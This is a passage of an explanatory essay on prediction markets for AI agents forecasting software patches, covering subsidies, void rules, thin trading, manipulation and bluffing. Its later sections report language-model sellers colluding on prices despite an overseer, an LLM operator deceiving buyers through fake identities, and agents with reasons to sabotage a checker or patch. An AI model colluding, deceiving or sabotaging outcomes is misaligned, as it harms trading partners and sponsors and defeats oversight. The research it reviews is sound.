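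Alice proves A and redeems her claim for $1. She and Bob each gain 10 cents, splitting the difference between the 80-cent price and $1. She only has to notice that somebody is selling claims on A for less than they are worth, so she doesn't need to know that Bob bought a claim on B.

A commenter asked why Bob doesn't convert his claim on B into a claim on A, since his proof shows that A is the stronger statement. DaemonicSigil agreed that he could. The longer route leaves him with an extra claim on B∧¬A, which is worthless here but could pay if A turned out false and B true. Even so, Bob takes more risk than in the earlier version, where he was sure of $1 whether or not A was true. Here he has spent 80 cents, and both of his claims may be worthless if nobody can prove or disprove A.

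Another commenter doubted that there was a problem to solve. A trader has to buy both claims before cancelling them, and at fair prices they cost $1, so cancelling is only useful for closing a position. DaemonicSigil replied that this is true of an ordinary market but not of a bounty. If the sponsor sells the pair for $1, someone who buys it and proves A only gets the $1 back. If the sponsor charges less, traders can buy the pair and cancel it for a profit, which is usually much easier than proving a theorem. If A trades at 50 cents, a prover can still profit by buying only claims on A. But if everyone already believes A, proving it earns almost nothing. DaemonicSigil called the problem minor, and for most markets it is. It matters most for well-known conjectures that nearly everyone believes, and a sponsor is likely to want those proved.

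### Does a market maker's subsidy leak too?

The logarithmic market maker described earlier is also designed to lose money, but traders can't extract money from it by cancelling pairs. Buying one YES claim and one NO claim, in either order, raises its total *C* by exactly $1, so a pair always costs $1. For example, with *b* = $100 and a YES price of 60 cents, 100 YES claims cost $70.85. That purchase lowers the NO price, so 100 NO claims then cost $29.15, for a total of $100. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a general theorem by Abernethy and colleagues that a market maker must set prices by a function like *C* to ensure that splitting up a purchase never changes its total cost.

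A different weakness of this subsidy is that it pays traders for improving the price even if nobody supplies a proof. Suppose the market on A opens at 50 cents although every mathematician is 98% sure that A is true. The first trader to notice pushes the price to 98 cents and earns $67.29 of the $69.31 subsidy if A is settled as true. A prover who arrives later can earn only the remaining $2.02.

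Opening a market on A at 98 cents avoids paying for common knowledge. But to leave $30 for the prover, the sponsor would need *b* of about $1,485 and could lose about $5,800 if A turned out false. A market on "someone will prove A by 31 December" that opens at 3 cents can offer the same $30 with *b* of about $8.56, and the sponsor can't lose more than $30.

### When a contract ends without a result

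Cancellation is voluntary and affects only the holder's own claims, while a void ends the contract for everyone. Suppose the computer that runs the tests breaks down on Friday morning, and whoever has the authority declares the patch contract void. The rules then have to determine who gets the collateral. Two common options are to refund what each holder paid and to give every claim 50 cents.

| How the contract ends | YES bought at 90¢ | NO bought at 10¢ |
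|---|---|---|
| Patch passes | +10¢ | −10¢ |
| Patch fails | −90¢ | +90¢ |
| Void with equal division | −40¢ | +40¢ |
| Void with refund | 0 | 0 |

Under equal division, an agent with 100 NO claims makes a $40 profit if the contract is voided. If the patch has a 90% chance of passing, the same claims break even on average when the contract settles normally, so the agent would profit from breaking the computer if doing so cost less than $40.

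Equal division also distorts prices. If *v* is the chance of a void and *q* is the chance that the patch passes if there is no void, a YES claim is worth (1 − *v*)*q* + *v*/2. At *q* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.2, that is 82 cents instead of 90. With a refund, the expected profit on a claim bought at price *p* is (1 − *v*)(*q* − *p*). This is positive exactly when *p* is below *q*, so the possibility of a void doesn't change the fair price.

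Refunds also give a worker who has failed to repair the patch more reason to sabotage the checker than equal division does. Suppose it becomes clear on Friday morning that the patch will fail. A worker who paid 90 cents for a YES claim is about to lose all of it, but a void would return the full 90 cents under a refund and only 50 cents under equal division. The sponsor could avoid voids by counting every breakdown as a failed test, but then the holders of NO claims would have the most to gain from a breakdown.

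### Contracts built to be voided

On Augur, a contract is invalid if none of the listed outcomes is correct or if its wording is ambiguous or subjective. The original rules divide an invalid contract's collateral equally among its outcomes. The Next Web (March 2019) reported that traders could profit from this by betting on impossible outcomes and voting to make the contract invalid.

The contract was on the price of ether at the end of March and offered three ranges: below $100, $100 to $1,000, and above $1,000. Its deadline fell a few hours before the month ended, which gave people grounds to call it invalid. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance describes in a report how such an attack works. The attacker first trades between its own accounts to make the contract look actively traded, then offers claims on the obvious outcome at what looks like a bargain price.

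Suppose the attacker deposits $1, receives one claim on each of three ranges and sells the middle one for 90 cents. The two unlikely claims it keeps have cost it 10 cents. If the contract is voided, each claim pays a third of a dollar, so the attacker collects 67 cents and the buyer of the middle claim loses 57 cents. The attack is profitable on average if the chance of a void is above 15%.

Augur required the creator of a contract to post a bond, which the creator lost if the contract proved invalid. But Binance noted that the bond didn't grow with the size of the market, while the attacker gains more with every claim it sells. The same account had already opened a similar contract for April.

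Augur's co-founder Joey Krug suggested letting people trade on whether a contract is valid, according to Finance Magnates' *Scammers are Exploiting a Massive Flaw on Augur*. An attacker would then have to keep bidding for "invalid", which could trigger a warning to other users. In the simplest version, each dollar backs a YES, a NO and an INVALID claim, and exactly one of them pays. If they trade at 76, 19 and 5 cents, the prices imply a 76/95, or 80%, chance of a pass if the contract is valid. Holders of NO claims would gain from a void only if they had also bought INVALID claims.

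Polymarket still allows an even split. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) lists Polymarket's ordinary final values as YES, NO and 50–50. If the report is that it is too early to tell, the question restarts, so a trader can't force an even split by asking for the result too soon.

Kalshi has used the last traded price instead. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, it did so in February 2026, when people disagreed about whether the rapper Cardi B had performed in the Super Bowl halftime show or only danced in the background. YES claims paid 26 cents and NO claims 74 cents, while Polymarket paid YES claims on the same event in full. Under this rule, nobody loses more from a void than they would have by selling at the last price. But an agent that holds 1,000 YES claims and expects a void can gain $100 by pushing the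 last trade up by 10 cents.

### Why refunds are hard to pay

Refunding what holders paid can cost more than the contract holds. In the patch market, the current holders paid 75 cents for YES and 40 cents for NO, a total of $1.15, but the contract holds only $1. The first agent took the other 15 cents as profit and may have left the market. Peterson and colleagues give a similar reason for choosing equal division: traders pass claims directly to one another, so Augur doesn't control the money they paid. Binance replied that the blockchain records those payments, so original buyers who still hold their claims could prove what they paid. That would not help the current YES holder, who bought the claim from another trader.

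The problem is easier to solve if everyone knows in advance what might void the contract. A conditional contract includes refunds by design. For example, a sponsor might ask, "If I hire worker X, will the patch pass?" and return all the money if it hires Y instead. The sponsor can ask the same about Y in a second contract. An agent that wants to bet $100 on each normally has to lock up $200, although it is sure to get $100 back from one of them.

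DaemonicSigil shows how share splitting reduces this to $100. Assuming the sponsor will hire either X or Y, the agent splits $100 into 100 X-claims, which each pay $1 if the sponsor hires X, and 100 Y-claims, which each pay $1 if it hires Y. The agent can then use these claims as money. If traders ask 0.8 X-claims for a claim that pays $1 if the sponsor hires X and the patch passes, 100 X-claims buy 125 such claims. The 0.8 rate is the market's estimate of X's chance of success. The agent can similarly spend its Y-claims on a bet about Y. If it keeps them, they pay $100 when the sponsor hires Y, which refunds its stake on X.

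The same method can give traders a full refund if the patch contract is void. Each trader splits its money into claims on "the contract is valid" and claims on "the contract is void", pays for everything with the "valid" claims and keeps the "void" claims.

| Agent | Money put in | Void | Patch passes | Patch fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought YES at 60¢, sold it at 75¢ | 60¢ | 60¢ | 75¢ | 75¢ |
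| Bought YES at 75¢ and kept it | 75¢ | 75¢ | $1 | 0 |
| Bought NO at 40¢ and kept it | 40¢ | 40¢ | 0 | $1 |
| Sum | $1.75 | $1.75 | $1.75 | $1.75 |

If the contract is voided, every payment between the agents becomes worthless, so they all get back what they put in. This guarantee requires the contract to lock up $1.75 instead of $1, and it prevents the first agent from taking its profit in cash on Wednesday.

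### When the price decides the condition

If the sponsor hires whichever worker has the higher conditional price, traders can influence which contract pays out and which is refunded. Suppose X has a 60% chance of success and trades at 60 cents, while Y has a 50% chance but trades at 20 cents. An agent that knows both chances could correct Y's price to 50 cents, but the sponsor would then hire X, the contract on Y would be refunded, and the agent would earn nothing. If the agent instead pushes Y's price to 61 cents, the sponsor hires Y. With the logarithmic market maker at *b* = $100, the agent then earns $19.8 on average, and the sponsor gets the worse worker. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's general result that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader can gain by getting a worse option chosen.

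*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes an alternative in which the sponsor chooses at random and gives every option some chance. If the payments are larger when the sponsor picks an unlikely option, an agent gains by correcting both prices honestly. This requires the sponsor to sometimes hire the worker it expects to do worse.

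## What goes wrong when few agents trade?

A market on whether one patch passes its tests may attract no traders. Many people enjoy betting on elections and football, but an agent would trade on a patch only to make money. Without a subsidy, its profit has to come from another agent's loss.

This makes every offer suspicious. Suppose an agent offers to buy YES claims at 60 cents. A second agent, which gives the patch a 50% chance, would like to sell but hesitates because the buyer may have already run the tests.

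### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that among fully rational traders this suspicion can stop trade altogether. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- The traders have already shared out their risks, so no further trade would benefit one of them without hurting another.
- None of them enjoys risk.
- They agree on how to interpret evidence, meaning how likely any finding would be if the patch worked and if it didn't. They may still disagree about how likely the patch is to work.
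- When they trade, it is common knowledge that everyone accepts the trade: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Each trader then learns something in private. Under these assumptions, this information gives them no reason to trade. At most they are indifferent to a trade, and if they all dislike risk, they refuse it. The proof is by contradiction. If private news could lead to a trade that benefited someone and hurt nobody, the traders could have agreed in advance to make that trade whenever such news arrived. The first assumption rules out such an agreement.

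Milgrom and Stokey's numerical example also fits the patch market. Suppose 100 similar patches fall into five types, and each of two agents has a tool that narrows down a patch's type.

| Type | Pass | Fail | First agent's tool shows | Second agent's tool shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
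| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The patch is of type 3. The first agent sees "3 or 4", and 20 of the 30 patches of those types pass, so it would like to buy a YES claim at 50 cents. The second sees "2 or 3", and 20 of the 30 patches of those types fail, so it would like to buy the matching NO claim at 50 cents. Each expects to gain about 17 cents.

But on a type 1 patch, the second agent would know the type and refuse to buy NO. So if the first agent sees "1 or 2" and the second accepts the bet, the patch must be type 2, which usually fails. The first agent should therefore refuse whenever it sees "1 or 2", and for the same reason the second should refuse whenever it sees "4 or 5". That leaves type 3 as the only type on which both might accept, and half of those patches pass. Neither agent can expect to profit from the bet, so even a slightly risk-averse agent turns it down.

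Hanson (2003) notes in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* that real markets attract surprisingly heavy speculation, perhaps because people are irrational or use bets to show off their expertise. He doubts that new markets could attract much more speculation without taking it from existing ones. Adam, the user who bet that his bug would not be fixed, had a better reason to trade, because his claim insured him against going without the fix.

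Fear of better-informed traders can drive agents out of a market even if none of them reasons as far as the theorem requires. Suppose an agent with no special knowledge gives the patch a 60% chance and offers both to buy and to sell YES claims. Some of its customers already know the result, and the others are equally likely to buy or sell. The table shows the prices at which the agent breaks even.

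| Customers who know the result | Agent buys YES at | Agent sells YES at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 55¢ | 65¢ |
| 5 in 10 | 33¢ | 82¢ |
| 9 in 10 | 7¢ | 97¢ |

Most people who bet on an election know little that others don't. But an agent's main reason to trade in a patch market is that it has inspected the patch, so the gap between the buying and selling prices will be wide.

Leaving an offer open is also risky. *Issues In Information Market Design* explains that the trader loses when news goes against the offer and gains nothing when news favors it. Traders therefore make offers where they expect a quick response, and markets with little trading stay that way. In Hanson's extreme case, one person knows something about an event and everyone else is aware of knowing nothing about it. Nobody will bet against that person, so the information never reaches the price.

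### Cheap attention and identical opinions

AI agents could help because they cost little to run. Few programmers would spend an hour reading code for a chance to win $5, but an agent that can read the code for a few cents might.

Traders that cost little to run may still not trade. *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (2022) describes a market in which simple trading programs bet on whether scientific findings would replicate. The programs stayed out when they had too little information, and the market evaluated only about a third of the test findings, so its 89.4% accuracy covers only that third. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues added people to similar markets and paid them only if they made at least three trades.

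Agents that run on the same model may also try to take the same side of every bet. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated share markets with 15 agents each. After one announcement about a company's finances, agents all running on the small open model Mistral 7B only tried to buy, while agents all running on Qwen 2.5 7B only tried to sell. They could still trade because the experimenters had placed large standing orders on both sides. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI agents traded more when their beliefs differed more.

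A market that uses several models can still get most of its orders from one of them. In another of Li and Bandyopadhyay's experiments, Mistral agents made up a third of the traders. Rewording an announcement of layoffs raised their share of the orders from 17.5% to 57.4%, because it made them much more willing to trade and the other agents slightly less willing.

Larger models also tend to agree. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared five models on 113 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used two from the specialist model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% gets 0 and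 perfect foresight gets 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. With so few questions, the ranking is more reliable than the exact numbers.

Correlated errors matter more than agreement, which does no harm when the models are right. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked six Claude and Qwen models about 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without letting them search. The average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.42 on questions settled before 2025 and 0.62 on those settled from mid-2025, whose answers the models were less likely to have learned in training. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising result gives every sensible forecaster a large error.

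The same problem affects the error correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 Metaculus questions. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who always answer 50% have perfectly correlated errors even though they share no mistaken belief about any question.

Multiple-choice tests avoid this difficulty, because two models can choose different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was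 right on 98.4%.

Correlated errors limit what a crowd can add. If *n* equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.6, ten agents are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about 1.7.

An automated market maker lets like-minded agents trade without needing each other as partners. In simulations from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), agents based on a single model family traded alongside a market maker and random traders. The price followed the asset's true value more closely when the agents made up more of the market. Those agents judged the value well, but copies of a model that misjudges a patch would push the price to the wrong level, and there might be no other trader to correct it.

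### What a subsidy buys

The market maker's subsidy also gives agents a reason to investigate. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents, and an agent that inspects the patch will be 90% sure whether it passes or fails. If the agent then moves the price to match its belief, it gains *b* ln(0.9/0.5) when it is right and loses *b* ln(0.5/0.1) when it is wrong. At *b* = $100, it gains about $59 or loses about $161. The agent is right nine times out of ten, so it gains 0.368*b* on average, or about $37, which is more than the $20 of computing time the inspection costs.

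| *b* | Sponsor's largest loss | Agent right | Agent wrong | Agent's average gain | After paying $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $6.93 | +$5.88 | −$16.09 | +$3.68 | −$16.32 |
| $55 | $38.12 | +$32.33 | −$88.52 | +$20.24 | +$0.24 |
| $100 | $69.31 | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | +$36.81 | +$16.81 |

Inspecting the patch breaks even when *b* is just above $54, so an agent inspects it at *b* = $100 but not at *b* = $10. At $10, an agent that already knew the answer would still collect a few dollars.

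The agent's average gain is the sponsor's average loss. For a project with 5,000 subtasks and *b* = $55, the sponsor locks up about $191,000 and spends an average of about $101,000, nearly all of which pays for computing time. At *b* = $100, it locks up $347,000 and spends an average of $184,000 for the same answers.

In practice, the sponsor doesn't know in advance what each inspection costs. A question that costs $50 to investigate needs a *b* of about $136. If the sponsor set *b* at $55 for every question, that one would go unanswered, and the sponsor would overpay for any question that costs $5 to investigate.

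Too large a subsidy attracts duplicate work, as a large bounty does. Suppose two agents would reach the same conclusion, and only the first to trade profits from it. At *b* = $100, each would earn about $18 on average if both inspected the patch, which is less than the inspection costs, so the second has no reason to join in. At *b* = $200, both would make a profit.

With a larger *b*, agents also need more money to move the price. Moving it from 50 to 90 cents takes $161 at *b* = $100 but only $16 at *b* = $10, which makes the price cheap to manipulate. Chakravorti and colleagues adjusted the liquidity in their markets so that programs with $500 each and people with $25 each could both influence the price.

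Liquidity can change during trading. Hossain and colleagues describe evidence markets in which *b* falls as traders submit better evidence, and the reward for new evidence depends on how uncertain the market still is. They prove that the sponsor's loss remains bounded.

### Gaps and spreads on Polymarket

Even on Polymarket, where some markets are very busy, traders leave some apparently certain profits uncollected. Gebele and colleagues measured how long 624 price inconsistencies between linked contracts lasted, observing the order books in separate one-hour windows. Of these, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes, and most of the others closed within seconds or minutes. Traders may have knowingly left the long-lasting ones alone, since profiting from them usually required locking up money until settlement.

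The profits from such gaps were also small. Gebele and colleagues found about $1.1 million in total, or $34 an event, in trading records covering 32,702 events up to the end of 2025. Ten addresses made about three quarters of the profits from converting claims before settlement. The median profit on a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026. Traders will evidently accept profits of a few cents when a program can repeat the same calculation in thousands of markets, but profits that small would not cover the cost of inspecting a patch if each inspection costs $20.

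Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, measured the cost of trading in 600 Polymarket markets, the 100 largest by volume and 500 chosen at random. The spread is the difference between the lowest price at which someone offers to sell and the highest price at which someone offers to buy. The median spread was 4% of the price, or 2 cents, for claims priced near 50 cents, and about 18% for claims below 10 cents. A buyer who accepts the lowest offer pays half the spread above the midpoint of the two prices. That is about 2% for a claim near 50 cents, compared with less than 0.1% for heavily traded American shares.

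Dubach also measured depth, the total size of the offers waiting at the ten best prices on each side. Other things equal, a market with twice the trading volume had about a third more depth, and one that had been open twice as long had about 17% more. A patch market that opens on Monday and closes on Friday would have little trading volume and little time to gain depth.

These figures probably understate the problem for small tasks. Dubach drew the random sample only from markets with at least 100 trades in four weeks, and a patch market with a dozen trades would not have qualified.

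### Fewer markets, shared markets or none

The simplest remedy is to ask fewer questions. If a sponsor locked up $1,000 across 100 markets, *b* would be about $14 in each. A $20 inspection would then earn an agent only about $5 on average, so nobody would buy one. The same $1,000 is enough for 26 markets in which an inspection covers its cost.

If the sponsor instead combines many small questions into one large one, it learns less about each part. Suppose a program has 20 independent parts, each with a 95% chance of working, so the whole program has a 36% chance. An agent that makes one part certain to work raises this to 38%, so it would need more than 1,000 YES claims to recover $20 spent on the work.

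Hanson's remedy is to let one market maker handle all combinations of related outcomes. Suppose two patches use the same library, each has a 50% chance of passing, and they pass or fail together 90% of the time. If an agent pushes the first patch's price to 99 cents, the second patch's price rises to about 89 cents without anyone trading on it. If traders eventually discover both results, a sponsor using *b* = $100 also pays less on average, $102 instead of $139 for two separate markets. However, the sponsor has to lock up $300 instead of $139 to cover the case it considered unlikely, where exactly one patch passes.

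The number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each yes-or-no question, so thirty questions have more than a billion. In 2003, Hanson considered calculating exact prices impractical beyond about that point. Larger markets have to restrict how the questions can depend on one another or use approximate prices, and traders might repeatedly exploit the approximation errors to take the sponsor's money.

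Shared liquidity doesn't supply traders either. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2013) describes DAGGRE, a market on foreign events with about 100 claims at a time and 300 users a month. Its planned successor, SciCast, was to have about 1,000 claims and 3,000 users, which is the same ratio of about three users per claim.

A batch auction brings the available traders together by matching all offers at a fixed time. Suppose two agents each check a market for five minutes a day at random times and won't leave offers open. Their visits would overlap about once every five months, but a daily auction at noon would let them trade every day. However, the price can't respond to news between auctions.

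The auction program can also combine bids on linked contracts, much as Polymarket pairs buyers of YES and NO. If a maintainer will adopt exactly one of three patches, bids of 40, 35 and 30 cents for the three YES claims total $1.05, which covers the $1 of collateral, so the program can fill all three bids without a seller. Neither method helps if only one agent knows anything and nobody will bet against it.

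The sponsor can also pay agents by a scoring rule, without a market. If only one agent answers, Hanson's market maker also works as a scoring rule. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's system, each agent submits a digital fingerprint of its forecasts and reveals them only after the deadline, so that nobody can copy them. But the sponsor still has to pay every agent separately, even if they all run on the same model and provide little more than one opinion. The sponsor also has to choose the agents, whereas in a market the agents decide which questions they know enough to trade on.

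Sometimes the sponsor doesn't need to reward accuracy. *Replication Markets* (2020) reviews projects in which researchers forecast whether 104 published findings would replicate, first in surveys that did not reward accuracy and then in prediction markets. The markets were right on 73% of the findings, and the surveys were only somewhat less accurate.

A sponsor may not even need a survey for a finished patch. If the full test suite costs less than $20 to run, the sponsor can run it instead of paying someone to predict the result. A forecast is worth buying when the test costs much more than the forecast, or when the patch doesn't exist yet.

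## Can an agent profit by misleading the market or changing the outcome?

When few agents trade on a patch and *b* is only $10, an agent with $16 can push the price from 50 to 90 cents. It might do this to mislead others about the patch's chances, which is price manipulation and makes the forecast wrong. It might also buy NO claims and then break the patch, which is outcome manipulation. The forecast can still be accurate in that case, but the chance to profit from the market will have helped cause the failure.

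### Bluffing and waiting

The logarithmic rule rewards an agent for honesty if it trades only once. Suppose instead that Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again, in a market with *b* = $100. The patch has two unrelated parts and passes only if both work. Each part has a 50% chance of working, so the price starts at 25 cents. Alice has inspected one part and Bob the other.

Alice finds that her part is broken. If she is honest, she pushes the price to almost zero and earns $28.8. If she bluffs, she buys YES claims until the price reaches 50 cents, as she would if her part worked. She will lose $40.5 on these claims. But if Bob's part works and he believes her, he expects the patch to pass and pushes the price to, say, 99 cents. Alice then bets against the patch until the price is almost zero, and gains $460.5 on that trade. Half the time Bob's part is broken too, and he pushes the price to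 zero before she can. The bluff earns $189.7 on average.

Bob should therefore be suspicious. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) solves a version of this game in which Alice must bet either honestly or as if her part works. With even chances, there is an equilibrium in which she bluffs a third of the time when her part is broken. Bob allows for this and stops at 75 cents, where bluffing and honesty earn Alice the same $28.8. Her last trade always corrects the price, but until then a sponsor may see 75 cents on a patch that Alice knows will fail.

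Alice can also wait for Bob to trade first. The table shows what an agent earns on average by trading first or second, if each agent trades once and honestly.

| What the two agents know | Trading first | Trading second |
|---|---|---|
| Each has inspected one of two parts, and both must work | $21.6 | $34.7 |
| Each has run a simulation of the whole patch that is right 80% of the time | $19.3 | $12.6 |

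When two agents each run a simulation, the results largely repeat each other, so whoever trades first takes most of the profit. When each agent instead knows the condition of a different part, that knowledge is worth more once the other part's condition is known, so both agents would rather wait. Chen and colleagues prove that both patterns hold generally for these two kinds of information, and that the honest equilibrium described earlier is the only one when the information is like that from the simulations.

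A sponsor often can't tell which kind of information its agents have. According to The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows*, Dimitrov and Sami found that deception can be profitable under a wide range of conditions. They proposed charging for later trades. Chen and colleagues instead shrink the profit from later trades, and prove that the price then approaches the right value exponentially fast. In the example, Alice's bluff against a trusting Bob stops paying if her last trade earns less than 30% of its normal profit. But an agent that discovers something new on Thursday also earns less for reporting it.

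### An agent paid according to the price

An agent may care about the price for reasons outside the market. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) gives the example of an actor whose salary depends on a market's forecast of a film's box-office revenue. The exchange uses play money, so the actor could raise the forecast at little cost.

Suppose a sponsor pays an agent an advance of 50 cents for every cent on the patch's price. Write *K* for what the agent would receive if the price rose from zero to $1, here $50. An agent with belief *q* pushes the price to the level *r* at which

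*b*(*r* − *q*) / (*r*(1 − *r*)) = *K*.

The left side is the rate at which the agent loses money by pushing the price further past its belief. With *q* = 0.8, it stops pushing at 97 cents if *b* is $10, at 86 cents if *b* is $100 and at 81 cents if *b* is $1,000. A sponsor who knew the agent's stake could work backwards from the 86-cent price to the agent's belief of 80%. If the stake is secret, the sponsor can't tell how much of the price comes from the agent's belief and how much from its stake.

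### Can a manipulator make the price more accurate?

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that traders who want to move the price can make it more accurate, because they attract better-informed traders who profit by trading against them. Suppose a manipulator bids 60 cents each for 200 YES claims on a patch that most agents give an even chance of working. An agent can sell it those claims without investigating and expect to gain $20. If the agent first spends $20 on an inspection that leaves it 90% sure whether the patch works, it sells only when the patch looks bad, at an expected profit of 50 cents a claim. That happens half the time, so the agent earns $50 on average, or $30 after paying for the inspection. If the bid were for only 20 claims, the inspection would cost more than it added to the agent's expected profit.

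The argument concerns the average over many markets. In Overcoming Bias' *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson accepts that a purchase can push a particular price up if other traders don't know how eager the buyer is. But when traders know that someone may want a high price, they allow for it, and sometimes overcorrect. In Hanson and Oprea's model, the direction manipulators want to push the price on average doesn't affect it, and more uncertainty about what they want can make the price more accurate. Hanson adds that this is not an absolute guarantee.

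Early experiments supported the argument. Deck and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some traders extra for a high price, and the other traders successfully allowed for the bias. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues paid manipulators according to what observers predicted after watching the market. The manipulators tried to move prices but didn't make the observers' predictions less accurate.

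In both experiments, manipulators bore their own trading losses. Deck and colleagues removed that restraint by paying manipulators only for the observers' mistakes. Eight traders each received a hint that was right two thirds of the time. A manipulator who knew the true answer held a third of all the money. Without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the hints was 0.69 in one session and 0.59 in another. In the session with manipulators, it was 0.02. Each condition had only one session, so the exact figures mean little, but the average price clearly stopped reflecting the traders' hints. Offers that nobody had yet accepted were still informative.

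An agent can sometimes correct a false price with much less money than the manipulator used to create it. At *b* = $100, pushing the price from 60 to 95 cents ties up $208, while pushing it back ties up only $46. If the true chance is 60%, the manipulator loses about $56 on average with each push. The manipulator can keep the price wrong only by accepting repeated losses or if the other agents run out of money first.

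Other traders must also notice the manipulation. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money that could then be converted into charitable donations. They pushed the price up by 5 percentage points in some markets, down by 5 in others, and left the rest alone. The average gap between the raised and lowered prices was 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, and 5.6 after 60 days. Each push cost at most about $2 at the donation rate.

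A 5-point shift may have lasted because it looked plausible and traders treated the new price as evidence. Prices recovered faster in busier markets and in those whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find an independent estimate. Likewise, in a simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a rich trader distorted the price for longer when others followed the crowd or learned slowly. Agents trading on a finished patch can run the tests themselves, so they depend less on the price than people betting on an election do, but they still need enough money to trade on the results.

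### One operator with many agents

An operator can also make one opinion look like several. Suppose an agent's inspection is right two thirds of the time. If one agent buys YES claims on a patch that others gave a 50% chance, they should raise their estimate to 67%. If five independent agents buy, the estimate should rise to 97%. An operator who runs all five accounts can make the same five purchases after a single inspection, or none.

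An operator with several accounts can also escape a bad reputation. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) describes a used-car market in which language models ran all twelve sellers and twelve buyers. One operator controlled several of the seller identities and described bad cars as good ones. When buyers' ratings ruined one identity, the operator replaced it with a new one. The operator took less than 5% of sales revenue when it controlled three of the twelve identities and 10–17% when it controlled nine. Buyers also made about 40% fewer bids when it controlled nine. In a test with six false identities, instructing buyers to compare each listing with its price and the seller's record cut the operator's share by roughly 30%. An exchange for binary claims would have the same weakness if it relied on traders' records.

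### Collusion between language models

Agents with different operators may cooperate at everyone else's expense. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied a market in which five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal. Each lot was worth $80 to the sellers and $100 to the buyers. Sellers that could message one another coordinated more and asked for higher prices.

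| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages, with an overseer watching for collusion | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages, with a threat to shut down sellers with low margins | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 |

The sellers coordinated without much success because higher asking prices also meant fewer sales. The profit figures are too uncertain to rank most of the conditions. The price results are clearer, with the overseer making little difference once an order from management gave the sellers a strong reason to keep prices high. An operator that selects agents only by profit may create similar pressure.

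Mixing models doesn't reliably prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two patient language models raised prices by 22% in a pricing game, but only by 7% when they had different information. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program ended the cooperation. But in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers earned the highest total profit of any group, though the difference wasn't statistically clear.

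These experiments concern goods, but for claims the more relevant danger is that informed agents may trade too little. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review, reports that informed traders trained by reinforcement learning can sustain high profits by under-reacting to what they know, without agreeing to do so. Suppose two agents know that a patch will pass while careless traders keep offering YES claims at 60 cents. If both agents buy slowly, the price stays low and they can keep buying. Buying slowly gains them nothing when they trade only with a logarithmic market maker, because their combined profit then depends only on the opening and closing prices.

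Traders who can influence the result have another way to collude. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses a market that settles on the votes of its own two traders. If the second trader is likely enough to trade, the first sets a price that lets them split the profit instead of one that reflects the likely result. In one example with a quadratic scoring rule like the Brier score, a 5% chance that the second will trade is enough.

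### When failure pays better

Suppose a worker receives a bonus of *w* dollars if the patch passes and also holds *M* NO claims. It gets *w* if the patch passes and *M* if it fails, so it prefers failure when

*M* > *w*.

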